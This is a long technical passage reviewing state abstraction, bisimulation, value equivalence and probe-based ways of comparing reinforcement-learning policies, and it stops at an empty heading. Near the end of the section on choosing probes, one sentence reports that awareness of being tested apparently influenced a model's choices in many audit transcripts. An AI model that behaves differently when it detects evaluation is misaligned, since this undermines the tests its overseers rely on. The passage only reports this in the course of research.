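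Most of these levels coincide when we compare policies. An induced chain has only one action, so the three middle levels all merge states of equal value, and the last level merges all states. The remaining choice is between bisimulation and equal value. Merging states of equal value can discard what a policy's memory does, even if the chain's states include that memory. In the maze where both ends give 1 point, an agent at the fork has the same value with "left" or "right" in memory, so these two states merge, but a bisimulation with visible actions keeps them separate.

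### What merging nearly equal states can cost

Exact equality is often too strict to be useful. When Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated random environments with 100 states, no two states had identical optimal action values. They therefore allowed two states $s$ and $t$ to merge if

$$|Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(t,a)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every action }a,$$

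where $Q^*$ is the optimal action value in the original MDP.

Their result assumes finitely many states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. The rewards and transition probabilities of each merged state are weighted averages over its members, and the weights can be any fixed ones that add up to 1. If an agent finds the best policy for the merged model and follows it in the original environment, its value from any state is below the optimum by at most

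$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof first bounds $D$, the largest gap between an action value in the merged model and the true optimal one. Averaging over merged states adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and errors in the values of later states add at most $\gamma D$. So $D\le\varepsilon+\gamma D$, which gives $D\le\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Next, the merged model's values may be too high by up to $D$ for one action and too low by up to $D$ for another, so a single choice based on them loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The agent may lose this much at every step, so the discounted sum of its losses is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

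With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most $0.02/0.01=2$ on a scale from 0 to 10. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.05, the bound is at least 10, so it no longer restricts the loss.

Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues used $\gamma=0.95$ in their experiments, so no value could exceed 20. In a task where a taxi collects and delivers passengers, merging states reduced the agent's score only once $\varepsilon$ passed 0.025, where the bound reaches 20. The score then fell sharply, because an agent without the information it needs to reach the goal gets no reward. In the random environments, which have many near-optimal policies, the score fell smoothly. Abel and colleagues solved each task before merging its states, so their experiments show how much compression is possible but not how to find it with little computation.

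A learner could instead merge states whose rewards and probabilities of entering each class differ by at most $\varepsilon$, which it can estimate without solving the task. Abel and colleagues' bound for this is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\big(1+\gamma(|S|-1)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. With 100 states, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it comes to about 1,800 points on a scale that ends at 10.

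Congeduti and Oliehoek (2022) explain in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* that merging states usually destroys the Markov property. What happens next depends on which of the merged states the agent is actually in, and therefore on how it got there. A model with fixed weights leaves out this history, as in the junction example, so the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad unless the merged states are required to be similar. Some methods avoid fixed weights and plan for the worst case among the merged states.

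*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the condition on optimal action values. It treats a set of concepts as a state abstraction, merging states that have the same description in terms of those concepts, and relies on the condition to limit the loss.

### Soft abstractions that become finer during learning

A learner also has to decide how coarse its abstraction should be, and the best level may change as it learns. Rosas addresses this with soft state-action abstractions, in which an encoder gives each state a probability of belonging to each merged state, instead of assigning it to just one, and does the same for actions. A decoder translates the agent's abstract choices back into real actions.

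The MDP homomorphism, an older idea, compresses actions as well as states. Like lax bisimulation, it can match differently named actions. In walking, for example, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left one is planted, and vice versa. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023) extends homomorphisms to continuous states and actions. It proves that these maps preserve values and that an optimal policy for the smaller MDP can be turned into one for the original.

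Rosas gives up exact preservation. He proves that the error in the agent's estimate of the optimal values is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{learning error}+\text{abstraction error}\big).$$

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the compressed task, and a bisimulation metric bounds the abstraction error, which comes from the compression. When the two are equal, even perfect learning within the current abstraction could only halve the bound on the total error. The agent therefore starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it whenever the learning error falls to about the size of the abstraction error.

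Rosas tested this on three small tasks: moving between four rooms, driving a taxi, and fetching a key to open a door. The table gives the fraction of the original state-action pairs that each method kept. For the soft abstractions it is an effective number, computed from the information the encoder retained at the first point where the agent's policy performed optimally.

| Task | Bisimulation | MDP homomorphism | Soft abstraction |
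|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 |
| Taxi | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 |
| Key and door | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 |

Bisimulation merged no states in any of the tasks. The soft abstractions kept far less because they only had to preserve what the agent needed to act optimally. They don't have to preserve the values of other policies, so they are a poor basis for comparing two policies. The experiments cover only tasks small enough to list every state.

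### Models that give the same values

An agent that plans ahead needs a model of its environment, and the model can also leave out whatever doesn't affect value. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) define when two models are interchangeable for planning. Their definition uses the Bellman update, which looks one step ahead under a policy $\pi$ and uses a function $v$ to score the next state:

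$$(T_\pi v)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big).$$

Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

For example, suppose a hall leads to room 1 or room 3 with probability 0.5 each, but in a model of the environment it always leads to room 2. If $v$ is 0, 1 and 2 in the three rooms, the average next score is 1 in both the environment and the model, so the model is value equivalent to the environment for this function. If we add a second function that is 0, 1 and 4 in the three rooms, its average is 2 in the environment but 1 in the model, so the model is not value equivalent for the two functions together.

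Adding policies or functions can only remove models from the equivalent set. Grimm and colleagues calculated how quickly this happens when the rewards are known. With $m$ policies and $k$ functions, the number of free parameters left in the transition probabilities is at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A|-mk\big),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. This assumes that no function is a weighted sum of the others and that no policy is a weighted sum of the others, even if the weights vary from state to state. With ten states and two actions, two policies are enough, one that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second. Each further function then lowers the bound by 20. With ten functions it reaches zero, and only the true model is left.

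A perfect model leaves nothing out, so a year later *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) weakened the requirement. A model now qualifies if every chosen policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Many models can pass this test even when it includes all policies. If the three rooms give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at every step whatever the agent does, the model that always leads to room 2 gives the right value for every policy. The function with values 0, 1 and 4 no longer excludes this model, because it isn't the value function of any policy. Similarly, if the background of an image never affects value, the background can change in any way in the model.

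A model that gives the right values for all deterministic policies is enough to find an optimal policy, because every MDP of this kind has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Leaving out even one deterministic policy can break this guarantee, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may give it too low a value. A model that is right for all deterministic policies can still give the wrong values for stochastic ones. Grimm and colleagues show this with a three-state example in which only a stochastic policy can go back and forth between two of the states.

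### Equal values can hide different policies

Value equivalence compares models for a chosen set of policies. To compare policies in a fixed environment, we can instead choose a set of reward functions. Two policies are then equivalent if they have equal expected returns under every reward function in the set. A larger set gives a finer equivalence, and three choices of set give standards from the trajectory view.

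| Rewards for which expected returns must match | Resulting standard |
|---|---|
| One reward | Equal returns |
| Every reward on the current state and action | Equal counts |
| Every score computed from a whole trajectory | Equal trajectories |

For the middle row, we can use a reward that gives 1 point for one particular action in one particular state and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected return is then its expected count for that state and action, so two policies with equal expected returns under every such reward have equal expected counts. The converse is the earlier result that equal counts imply equal returns.

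Policies that are equivalent under one reward can therefore stop being equivalent when the reward changes. If both ends of a maze give 1 point, an agent that always turns left and an agent that always turns right have the same expected return. If the right end stops giving points and both agents keep the same policies, the first still gets 1 point and the second gets none.

Equivalent policies can stop being equivalent when the user's attitude to risk changes, even if the rewards stay the same. For a user who cares about the average of the worst half of runs, the policy of value 9 without a coin toss still scores 9, while the one with a coin toss scores 0. Their value functions don't capture this difference. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) shows that models with proper value equivalence are not sufficient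 for planning when risk matters, and proposes matching distributions of returns instead of averages. The general version of this method works for every measure of risk but is intractable, so the paper also gives a practical version for measures chosen in advance.

Policies with equal values can also differ in what they remember. Suppose two delivery robots pass a coloured sign, and one stores the colour but never uses it. Their trajectories are the same, so no reward computed from trajectories can distinguish them while the policies stay fixed. But if developers start rewarding reports of the colour and train both robots further, the robot that stores the colour only has to learn to use that memory, while the other must first learn to store it. Bisimulation also misses this difference unless the memory contents are visible, as with the agents that differed only in whether they counted their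 steps.

### When the purpose changes

The best argument for value-consistent abstraction is that an agent with limited capacity must leave something out, and it needs a purpose to decide what. Grimm and colleagues found support for this in 2020 when they trained models of limited capacity either to predict transitions as accurately as possible or to give the right Bellman updates, and then used each model to find a policy. In a four-room grid, a game of catching a falling object and a pole-balancing task, the models trained on Bellman updates led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited, possibly because the models trained to predict transitions used capacity on details that don't affect value.

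But those experiments trained and tested each model on the same task, and in practice the task may change after deployment. If the warehouse later paints the walls of hazardous areas red, the parcel robot that ignores wall colours can't adapt just by planning again with the new reward, because its merged states don't contain the colour.

Preparing for several tasks helps. Walsh and colleagues propose solving a sample of related tasks and keeping every variable that matters in at least one of them. They warn that these variables may not be enough if the sample is small or the new task is unusual. In the warehouse, the robot would still ignore wall colour if no task in the sample included hazardous areas.

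Another approach preserves outcomes instead of rewards. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) merges two states only if every sequence of actions has the same expected outcomes from both, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of those outcomes. If the outcomes are parcels delivered and energy used, two states that differ only in expected energy use stay separate even while the reward ignores energy. The owner can later start penalizing energy use without making the abstraction invalid. This works only for purposes that depend on the listed outcomes, so someone still has to guess which outcomes may matter.

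Bisimulation protects against a wider range of changes. In *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) give a general account of which properties are preserved when states are merged. They define each property by applying a one-step rule repeatedly. For instance, a state's value is its reward plus the discounted average value of the next states, and a state is safe if its observation is safe and all possible next states are safe. Value functions, safety conditions, bisimulation relations and bisimulation metrics can all be defined this way.

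Zhang and colleagues then consider mergers that preserve each state's observation and, for every action, the probability of reaching each merged state. They prove that these are exactly the mergers in the top row of the hierarchy, and that properties built from one-step rules carry over between the original system and the merged one. A safety condition chosen after the merger therefore also carries over, as long as it depends only on the preserved observations. Merging states by value doesn't guarantee this, because two states can have equal values when differences in their immediate rewards and futures cancel out, as with the 0.9 points now and the 1 point a step later.

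Bisimulation offers this protection, but it merged nothing in any of Rosas's three tasks. Zhang and colleagues name as a limitation that their results require exact preservation, so the results don't apply to states that match only approximately. The results also cover only what the observations include. If the parcel robot's designers leave wall colour out of the observations, even a bisimulation will merge a red wall with a white one.

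## Comparing policies by their responses to probes

An experimenter can probe a policy by giving it some information, then presenting a fixed observation and measuring the action probabilities. For example, to find out what an agent would do if the sign in a maze pointed the other way, the experimenter can turn the sign around.

Galozy argues that comparing trajectories can miss differences in how policies process information, and that bisimulation addresses a separate question, which is what states can be merged and what values are preserved when they are. That description fits bisimulation of an environment's states, but not bisimulation of induced chains that include memory. Probes still have a practical advantage, because the experimenter needs only the policy's actions and doesn't have to know its internal states or how the internal states of two networks correspond.

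### Response profiles

After a probe $p$, the policy's internal state $h$ has some probability distribution, which Galozy writes as $p(\pi)$. The response profile is the average action distribution at observation $o$ over these internal states:

$$R_\pi(p,o)=\mathbb E_{h\sim p(\pi)}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid o,h)\big].$$

In the first maze, the two probes could be a sign showing "left" and a sign showing "right", and $o$ could be the view of the fork. The experimenter has to put the guesser in the side room, since it never goes there itself. With probability 1, the reader turns left after the first probe and right after the second, while the guesser turns left after both.

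To compare two policies, Galozy fixes an observation $o^*$ and a set of probes $\mathcal P$, and takes the largest difference that any probe produces:

$$d_{\mathcal P,o^*}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\sup_{p\in\mathcal P}\big\|R_{\pi_1}(p,o^*)-R_{\pi_2}(p,o^*)\big\|_1.$$

The double bars stand for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all actions. It is twice the total variation distance, so it runs from 0 to 2. Two policies are $\epsilon$-behaviourally equivalent relative to $\mathcal P$ if this distance is at most $\epsilon$. Galozy calls the policies within $\epsilon$ of a given one an equivalence class, but only $\epsilon=0$ guarantees an equivalence relation. For larger $\epsilon$ the relation may not be transitive, just as "scores within 0.05 of" isn't.

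Galozy also defines a within-policy distance, which involves one policy and two probes $p_0$ and $p_1$:

$$d(\pi)=\big\|R_\pi(p_0,o^*)-R_\pi(p_1,o^*)\big\|_1.$$

This measure of sensitivity is 0 if the policy acts the same way after either probe, and 2 if the two probes never lead to the same action. The table compares sensitivity with the distance between policies for four pairs of policies. The contrarian is an agent that reads the sign and always turns the other way.

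| Pair | $d$ of the first | $d$ of the second | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader and guesser | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reader and contrarian | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always left and always right | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reader and a coin toss at the fork | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Equal sensitivity therefore doesn't make two policies equivalent. But if two policies are within $\epsilon$ of each other on both probes, their values of $d$ differ by at most $2\epsilon$, by the triangle inequality. In the last pair, they differ by exactly $2\epsilon$.

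Because the profile averages over $h$, it can hide a dependence on memory. The agent that tosses a coin at the entrance and the agent that tosses one at the fork both turn left half the time after either probe, so their profiles are equal and $d=0$ for each. A bisimulation that includes memory distinguishes them.

Probes also can't detect memory that never affects an action, such as a step count that the policy ignores. If a probe only gives the policy observations and lets it choose its own actions, the probe amounts to the start of a run in some environment, so policies with equal trajectories in every environment respond to it the same way. Such probes add to recordings from one environment by presenting situations that this environment doesn't produce.

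### A limit on the worst-case return

Sensitivity matters when the right action depends on something the agent can no longer see. Suppose there are two hidden modes, 0 and 1, such as the goal being on the left or the right, and each has a different best action at $o^*$. Let $x$ be the probability that the policy takes the best action for mode 0 after a probe that reveals mode 0, and let $y$ be the corresponding probability for mode 1. Galozy assumes that a wrong action reduces the expected return by at least $\Delta$, so the expected return is at most $V_{\max}-\Delta(1-x)$ in mode 0 and at most $V_{\max}-\Delta(1-y)$ in mode 1.

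Galozy's proof starts from the action probabilities after the probe for mode 1. There, the best action for mode 0 still has probability at least $x-d$, because no single action's probability can change by more than the whole L1 distance. The best action for mode 1 has probability $y$. These are different actions, so $x-d+y\le1$, and the smaller of $x$ and $y$ is at most $(1+d)/2$. The return under any odds of the two modes is a weighted average of the returns in each, so the worst odds put all the weight on the worse mode. This gives

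$$\min_P J(\pi\mid P)\le V_{\max}-\frac{\Delta}{2}(1-d),$$

where $J(\pi\mid P)$ is the expected return when the modes have odds $P$.

One step in this proof gives away more than it has to. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so any probability that some actions lose, others must gain. The gains add up to $d/2$ and so do the losses, which means that a single action's probability can change by at most $d/2$. With this in place of $d$, the same argument yields

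$$\min_P J(\pi\mid P)\le V_{\max}-\frac{\Delta}{2}\Big(1-\frac d2\Big).$$

The two bounds agree at $d=0$, where both are $V_{\max}-\Delta/2$. At $d=1$ the published bound is already $V_{\max}$, so it rules nothing out, while the tighter one is $V_{\max}-\Delta/4$. The tighter bound can't be improved under Galozy's assumptions, because a policy can attain it. With two actions, a policy that picks the right one with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac d4$ in each mode has sensitivity $d$, and it attains the bound if a wrong action lowers the value by exactly $\Delta$.

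A policy needs a high $d$ to do well in both modes, but a high $d$ isn't sufficient. The contrarian has $d=2$ and never reaches the goal. The bound also concerns the worst possible odds, so the guesser's $d=0$ doesn't matter to someone who is certain that the goal will stay on the left nine times out of ten.

### Averaging can erase sensitivity

Developers often combine policies, and the simplest way is to average their action probabilities. Let $\pi_\alpha$ give weight $\alpha$ to $\pi_1$ and $1-\alpha$ to $\pi_2$, and let $D_i$ be the difference between policy $i$'s profiles after the two probes. The difference for the average is $\alpha D_1+(1-\alpha)D_2$, so by the triangle inequality

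$$d(\pi_\alpha)\le\alpha\,d(\pi_1)+(1-\alpha)\,d(\pi_2).$$

Averaging can also remove sensitivity. The reader and the contrarian both have $d=2$, but their equal mixture turns left half the time whatever the sign shows, so its $d$ is 0. The same happens when any sensitive policy is mixed equally with one whose responses to the two probes are swapped, since $D_2=-D_1$ and the two cancel. Galozy concludes that the set of policies with $d>0$ is not closed under averaging.

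The mixture could instead pick one of the two policies at the entrance and keep it for the whole run. Its $d$ at the fork is still 0, although the sign determines the turn in every run. Measuring responses at one fixed observation can't reveal this, but trajectories would if a second fork followed and the same sign applied to both, because the agent would follow the sign twice or go against it twice.

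Galozy connects these results with distillation, where one network learns to imitate others, and with methods that average networks' parameters or outputs. But the proofs cover only averages of action probabilities, and other averages can behave differently. Suppose one policy's log odds of turning left are 12 after a left sign and 8 after a right sign, and another's are $-8$ and $-12$. The first nearly always turns left and the second nearly always turns right, so each has a $d$ below 0.001. Averaging the log odds gives 2 and $-2$, so the combined policy turns left with probability 0.88 after a left sign and 0.12 after a right sign, and its $d$ is about 1.52.

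### Similar rewards, different behaviour in rare cases

Galozy compared three policies in a gridworld over 300 episodes, with the probability of mode 0 set first to 0.9 and then, without further training, to 0.1. The shortcut policy had $d=0$ and did badly after the change. The policy that took a detour to learn the mode had $d=2$ and stayed stable, and a majority vote among policies had $d=1$. Galozy also mixed the shortcut and detour policies in varying proportions and found that robustness to the change grew roughly in line with $d$.

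That last result is almost inevitable given the arithmetic, so the gridworld illustrates the definition well but barely tests it. Suppose an agent in the first maze acts as the reader in a share $\alpha$ of its runs and as the guesser in the rest. Its sensitivity is $2\alpha$. It scores 0.9 under the original odds for any $\alpha$, and $0.1+0.8\alpha$ when the odds are reversed.

The second experiment tested whether ordinary training reduces sensitivity. On the first step, a recurrent network receives a bit that reveals the mode. It then has to match a series of random bits. Each match earns 0.1 points, while a mistake loses a point and ends the run. On the last step, the network receives an observation that contains nothing about the mode and earns a point if its action matches the mode. Galozy first trained the networks with both modes equally likely until $d$ exceeded 1.90, then continued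 training with one mode more common. The table gives the average final $d$ over ten random seeds.

| Share of the common mode | Final $d$ |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.939 |
| 80% | 1.911 |
| 90% | 1.853 |
| 95% | 1.743 |
| 96.5% | 1.517 |
| 98% | 1.369 |

Galozy gives margins of 0.449 for the 96.5 per cent row and 0.238 for the 98 per cent row, and labels them standard errors. The first margin is too large to be a standard error, because ten numbers between 0 and 2 with a mean of 1.517 can't have a standard error above about 0.29. The margins are probably standard deviations. If so, the drop from 1.939 to 1.369 is much larger than the noise. The drop also occurred with larger networks, where the final values at 98 per cent were 1.350, 1.422 and 1.266 for 32, 64 and 128 hidden units.

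At $d=1.369$, the tighter bound implies that the network picks the right action with probability at most 0.84 in at least one mode, while the published bound allows a probability of 1 in both. If the network chooses between two actions and is always right in the common mode, it is right about 68 per cent of the time in the rare one. Since the rare mode occurs in only 2 per cent of runs, the network is wrong in about one run in 160, and the average reward barely changes. Galozy found that $d$ fell before performance under reversed odds did, so a drop in $d$ could serve as an early warning.

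A theorem offers a partial explanation. Let the rare mode make up a share $\delta$ of training. Suppose that each step towards a higher return in the common mode also pushes $d$ down at a rate of at least $k$, and that the gradient of the rare mode's return has length at most $L$. The rare mode can then push back with at most $L$, so the net downward push is at least $(1-\delta)k-\delta L$. This is positive whenever

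$$\delta<\frac{k}{k+L}.$$

With $k=1$ and $L=4$, for example, training lowers $d$ if the rare mode makes up less than 20 per cent of runs. Improving the common mode does not necessarily push $d$ down, but Galozy measured the overall push from the reward during the erosion and found that it was towards lower $d$. The training also used weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters, and a bonus for random behaviour. Both may have contributed to the erosion, since rewards from the rare mode did little to counteract them.

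In both experiments, policies with similar rewards behaved differently in rare cases. The gridworld policies take visibly different routes, and the eroded networks give wrong answers that anyone can find by sorting recordings by mode, so neither experiment is an example of identical trajectories with different internals. The probe saves time because the experimenter can make the rare mode occur in every run.

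### Distances between agents in a team

Researchers who train teams of agents use their own policy distances to check whether the members have specialised. In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025) give two agents the same observations and average the Wasserstein distance between their action distributions. A team's diversity is the average of this distance over all pairs of agents.

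In one of their tasks, two robots joined by a rod with an off-centre load must pass through a gap. A team that shared one policy and a team with two separate policies both reached the maximum reward, but their diversity scores differed. When Bettini and colleagues added noise to the observations after training, the team with separate policies held up better. As in Galozy's gridworld, a behavioural measure distinguished policies that earned the same reward, and the difference mattered once conditions changed.

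These distances compare agents at matched observations, whereas $d$ compares one agent's responses to different information. They treat a policy as a rule from the current observation to action probabilities, so for an agent with memory, someone must also specify what it remembers at each observation. If both agents reach the fork having seen only left signs, a matched comparison shows no difference between one that reads signs and one that doesn't. Averaging also makes rare disagreements look small. Two agents that act identically at 99 observations out of 100 and take opposite actions at the last have an average L1 distance of 0.02, although their distance at that last observation is 2.

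A distance between policies can also depend on how the actions are numbered. Suppose there are five actions, and agent A always takes action 1, B takes action 4 and C takes action 5. If the distance is how far probability must move along the numbering, A is three times as far from B as B is from C, although the numbering may be arbitrary. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to motivate a learned alternative. They train a network to compress each agent's action distribution at a given observation into a distribution over hidden variables, then compare those distributions. In a test with 15 agents in three colours, each heading for the landmark of its own colour, agents of the same colour were close together by this measure. But a distance of zero proves equal behaviour only if the network maps different action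 distributions to different hidden distributions.

*HyperMARL* (2024) avoids the problem by using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and doesn't require a measure of how far apart two actions are. Galozy's L1 distance doesn't require one either. But like total variation, it ignores how close two actions are, so a robot that always steers at 10.0 degrees and one that always steers at 10.1 degrees are at the maximum distance of 2.

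### Testers of limited size

A set of probes is used to represent every possible interaction with a policy, and the Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory helps to show what a small set can miss. In that theorem, two prefixes are equivalent if no continuation makes one an acceptable string and the other not. The equivalence classes are the states of the smallest deterministic automaton that recognises the acceptable strings.

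Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, replaces the continuations with testers, which are controllers with at most $m$ memory states that interact with a partially observable environment for $T$ steps. Nixon merges two observation histories if every tester in a chosen family would face the same distribution of later observations after either one. Nixon proves that the merged model is unique and that no other model built from histories reproduces what these testers observe with fewer classes.

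This theorem merges histories of an environment, but we can apply the idea to policies by swapping the roles. A policy with memory takes in observations and puts out actions, much as an environment takes in actions and puts out observations, and the policy's internal state corresponds to the environment's hidden state. Nixon also defines a distance between two environments as the largest Kantorovich distance between their observation distributions over all testers in the family. With the roles swapped, it compares the action distributions of two policies instead.

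Nixon proves that removing testers from a family can hide differences between histories but can't reveal new ones, so passing a small set of probes is weaker evidence of equivalence than passing a larger set that contains it. The kind of tester also matters, because fixed, repetitive probes can miss differences that varied ones would catch. In one construction, a tester with a single memory state chooses between two actions, $A$ and $B$. Always choosing $A$ or always choosing $B$ reveals no difference between two histories. Tossing a coin at each step reveals one, because one outcome then has probability 0.25 after the first history and 0 after the second. A deterministic tester can also detect the difference if its choice may depend on the time step.

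Using every tester quickly becomes impractical as the testers' memory grows. With two actions and two observations, there are 64 deterministic testers with two memory states and more than a million with four. The running time of Nixon's exact method also grows exponentially with the number of steps. In small benchmark tasks, a few well-chosen testers gave the same distances as the whole family, but Nixon could confirm this only by doing the full computation that a small set is meant to avoid.

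### Choosing the probes

According to Galozy, whether probes can tell two strategies apart depends on the task as well as the probes, and how to design probes for environments with many possible observations remains an open question. One difficulty is that a network's $d$ depends on how long the experimenter waits, since the network may retain information about a sign for five steps but lose it after fifty.

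Rare histories are harder to cover. Suppose there are ten possible observations, and two policies act alike unless four particular observations appear in a row. A random probe of four observations has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing the difference. If $n$ independent random probes reveal nothing, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about $3/n$ of all such probes would, so ruling out a difference this rare takes about 30,000 probes. This bound applies only to probes drawn in the same way, and the four-observation sequence might be common where the policy will be used.

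One remedy is to choose probes that ought to matter, such as showing a warehouse robot every warning sign in the building. This finds failures that somebody has thought of. A wider search brings in situations that would never occur, where a difference between the policies may be harmless. Bettini and colleagues sample observations from actual runs because a policy's behaviour may be undefined where it had no training. Hu and colleagues also use only observations that occur in the task. Both choices leave out unusual histories that a probe could have created. An experimenter has to look for histories that are rare in the recordings but possible in use.

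Probes are also less informative if the system recognises a test and changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

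## Comparing the internal computation itself

Two policies can respond alike to every probe and still compute their responses differently. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defended psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On this view, one system can be intelligent and another not, even if they match in everything they do or would do.

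Block describes a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list all the conversations in which one party replies sensibly. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins like the current one and types the next sentence from it. It can reply sensibly to any remark, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

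Block thinks some differences in processing don't matter to whether something is intelligent. Suppose Martians behave just as we do, but one of the two species reasons directly in English sentences and the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block considers it chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent because of this difference. Psychologism excludes some kinds of processing but doesn't require one particular kind.

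### The same behaviour from a table

We can turn any policy into a machine like Block's if the number of steps is fixed and there are finitely many observations and actions. We list the original policy's action probabilities after every possible history, and the new policy looks them up. The two policies are then trajectory-equivalent in every environment with the same interface.

The original policy and the table are usually bisimilar too, even if the chains include memory. If the original policy's internal state depends only on its history, we can relate each history in the table to the internal state the policy would have after it. Related states have equal action probabilities and lead to related states, so the relation is a bisimulation. The exception is a policy that makes hidden random choices and stores them in memory, because the history does not contain those choices.

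One behaviourist reply to Block, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), is that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, so his example supports a form of behaviourism. This reply requires some difference in behaviour, but an exact table produces none until its fixed number of steps runs out.

Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that a short test would expose any such machine that could physically exist. He takes an estimate that the universe can hold at most $10^{120}$ bits and generously raises it to $10^{200}$. English carries about one bit per letter, so even a table of that size could cover only about 670 letters, or 140 words, which people speak in less than a minute.

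The same arithmetic applies to policies. With two possible observations per step, a table listing an action for every 100-step history needs more than $10^{30}$ entries. If a network with a billion parameters acts correctly on a large random sample of these histories, it can't be relying on such a table. Its behaviour and size together therefore limit what it could be computing, though many compact programs could still produce the same behaviour.

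Block anticipated the objection about the machine's size. The machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. He added that anyone who includes a limit on storage or search in the definition has conceded that internal processing matters.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether such a program would lack intelligence. An automatic procedure could convert an intelligent program into a lookup table step by step, without anyone writing the replies. If the original program has thoughts, it isn't obvious at which step they would disappear.

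We can compare policies without settling that dispute. We can replace a policy with its table if we need only the actions, but not if we plan to modify the policy. Changing one entry in the table changes the response to one history, while a small change to a program can affect its responses to many.

### What "internal" can mean

"Internal" can refer to stored information, to the features an action depends on, or to the algorithm. Stored information is whatever an observer with full access could read from the policy's memory, whether or not the policy uses it. The agent that counts its steps but ignores the count stores different information from an otherwise identical agent that doesn't count.

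An action depends on a feature of the input if changing that feature can change the action. This dependence is partly behavioural, since an experimenter can change the input and observe the action. Two policies that choose the same action for every possible input depend on the same features in this sense.

The algorithm is the series of operations that turns the input into an action. Suppose two programs check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One sorts the list and compares it with 1 to 10, and the other looks for duplicates. They always give the same answer and depend on the same input, but their algorithms differ.

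### How bisimulation reduces stored information

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study how much one can shrink a machine with hidden states without changing anything a user could detect. They want smaller simulated worlds for testing AI agents. Their machines, called transducers, take an input at each step, produce an output and update a hidden state, possibly at random. A transducer's interface gives the probability of each output sequence for each input sequence. In a simulated world, the inputs are the agent's actions and the outputs are its observations and rewards. For a policy, we swap these inputs and outputs, as with Nixon's theorem.

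Every interface has at least one such machine, which stores the whole history, much like Block's table. Rosas and colleagues shrink a machine by merging its bisimilar hidden states, which leaves its interface unchanged.

This is guaranteed only if, for every input, the merged states give each combination of output and next class the same probability. Rosas and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a reduction, but their definition of bisimulation checks outputs and classes separately. Suppose an agent faces a long row of forks. In one memory state, it tosses a coin to choose its first turn and repeats that turn at every later fork. In another, it chooses its first turn the same way but turns in the opposite direction at every later fork. From either state, it turns left first with probability 0.5 and moves into the "always left" state with probability 0.5. These probabilities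 match when checked separately, but the agent can turn left at both of the first two forks only if it starts in the first state.

Bisimulation doesn't always find the smallest machine. In a simplified version of their card example, a machine deals two red and two black cards from a shuffled pack, without putting any back, and an observer sees only the colours.

| What the machine stores | Number of hidden states |
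|---|---|
| The exact order of the remaining cards | 65 |
| The order of the remaining colours | 19 |
| How many cards of each colour remain | 9 |

Bisimulation reduces the first machine to the second by ignoring which particular red or black card comes next. The third machine has the same interface, but it chooses each colour at random when it deals the card instead of fixing the order in advance. Bisimulation can't reduce either of the first two machines to the third, because their states with different colour orders lead to different outputs.

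Reducing the machine that stores the whole history does give the nine states. Rosas and colleagues consider machines whose hidden state gives no information about future outputs beyond what the history gives. They prove that all such machines with the same interface reduce to the same smallest machine, apart from the names of the states. A policy without hidden random choices therefore reduces to the same machine as its table.

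A description can sometimes be even smaller if it allows negative "probabilities". But its hidden states are hard to interpret, and nobody can simulate them by random sampling. Rosas and colleagues conclude that designers must trade efficiency against interpretability.

The reduction discards stored information that can't affect later outputs, such as an unused step count or the identity of each red card. The reduced machine can't supply the suits if the observer later asks for them. The reduction also ignores how the machine computes its output within a step, because a hidden state describes only what the machine carries between steps. A policy that sorts a list and one that looks for duplicates can therefore reduce to the same machine.

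### Policies trained to imitate the same expert

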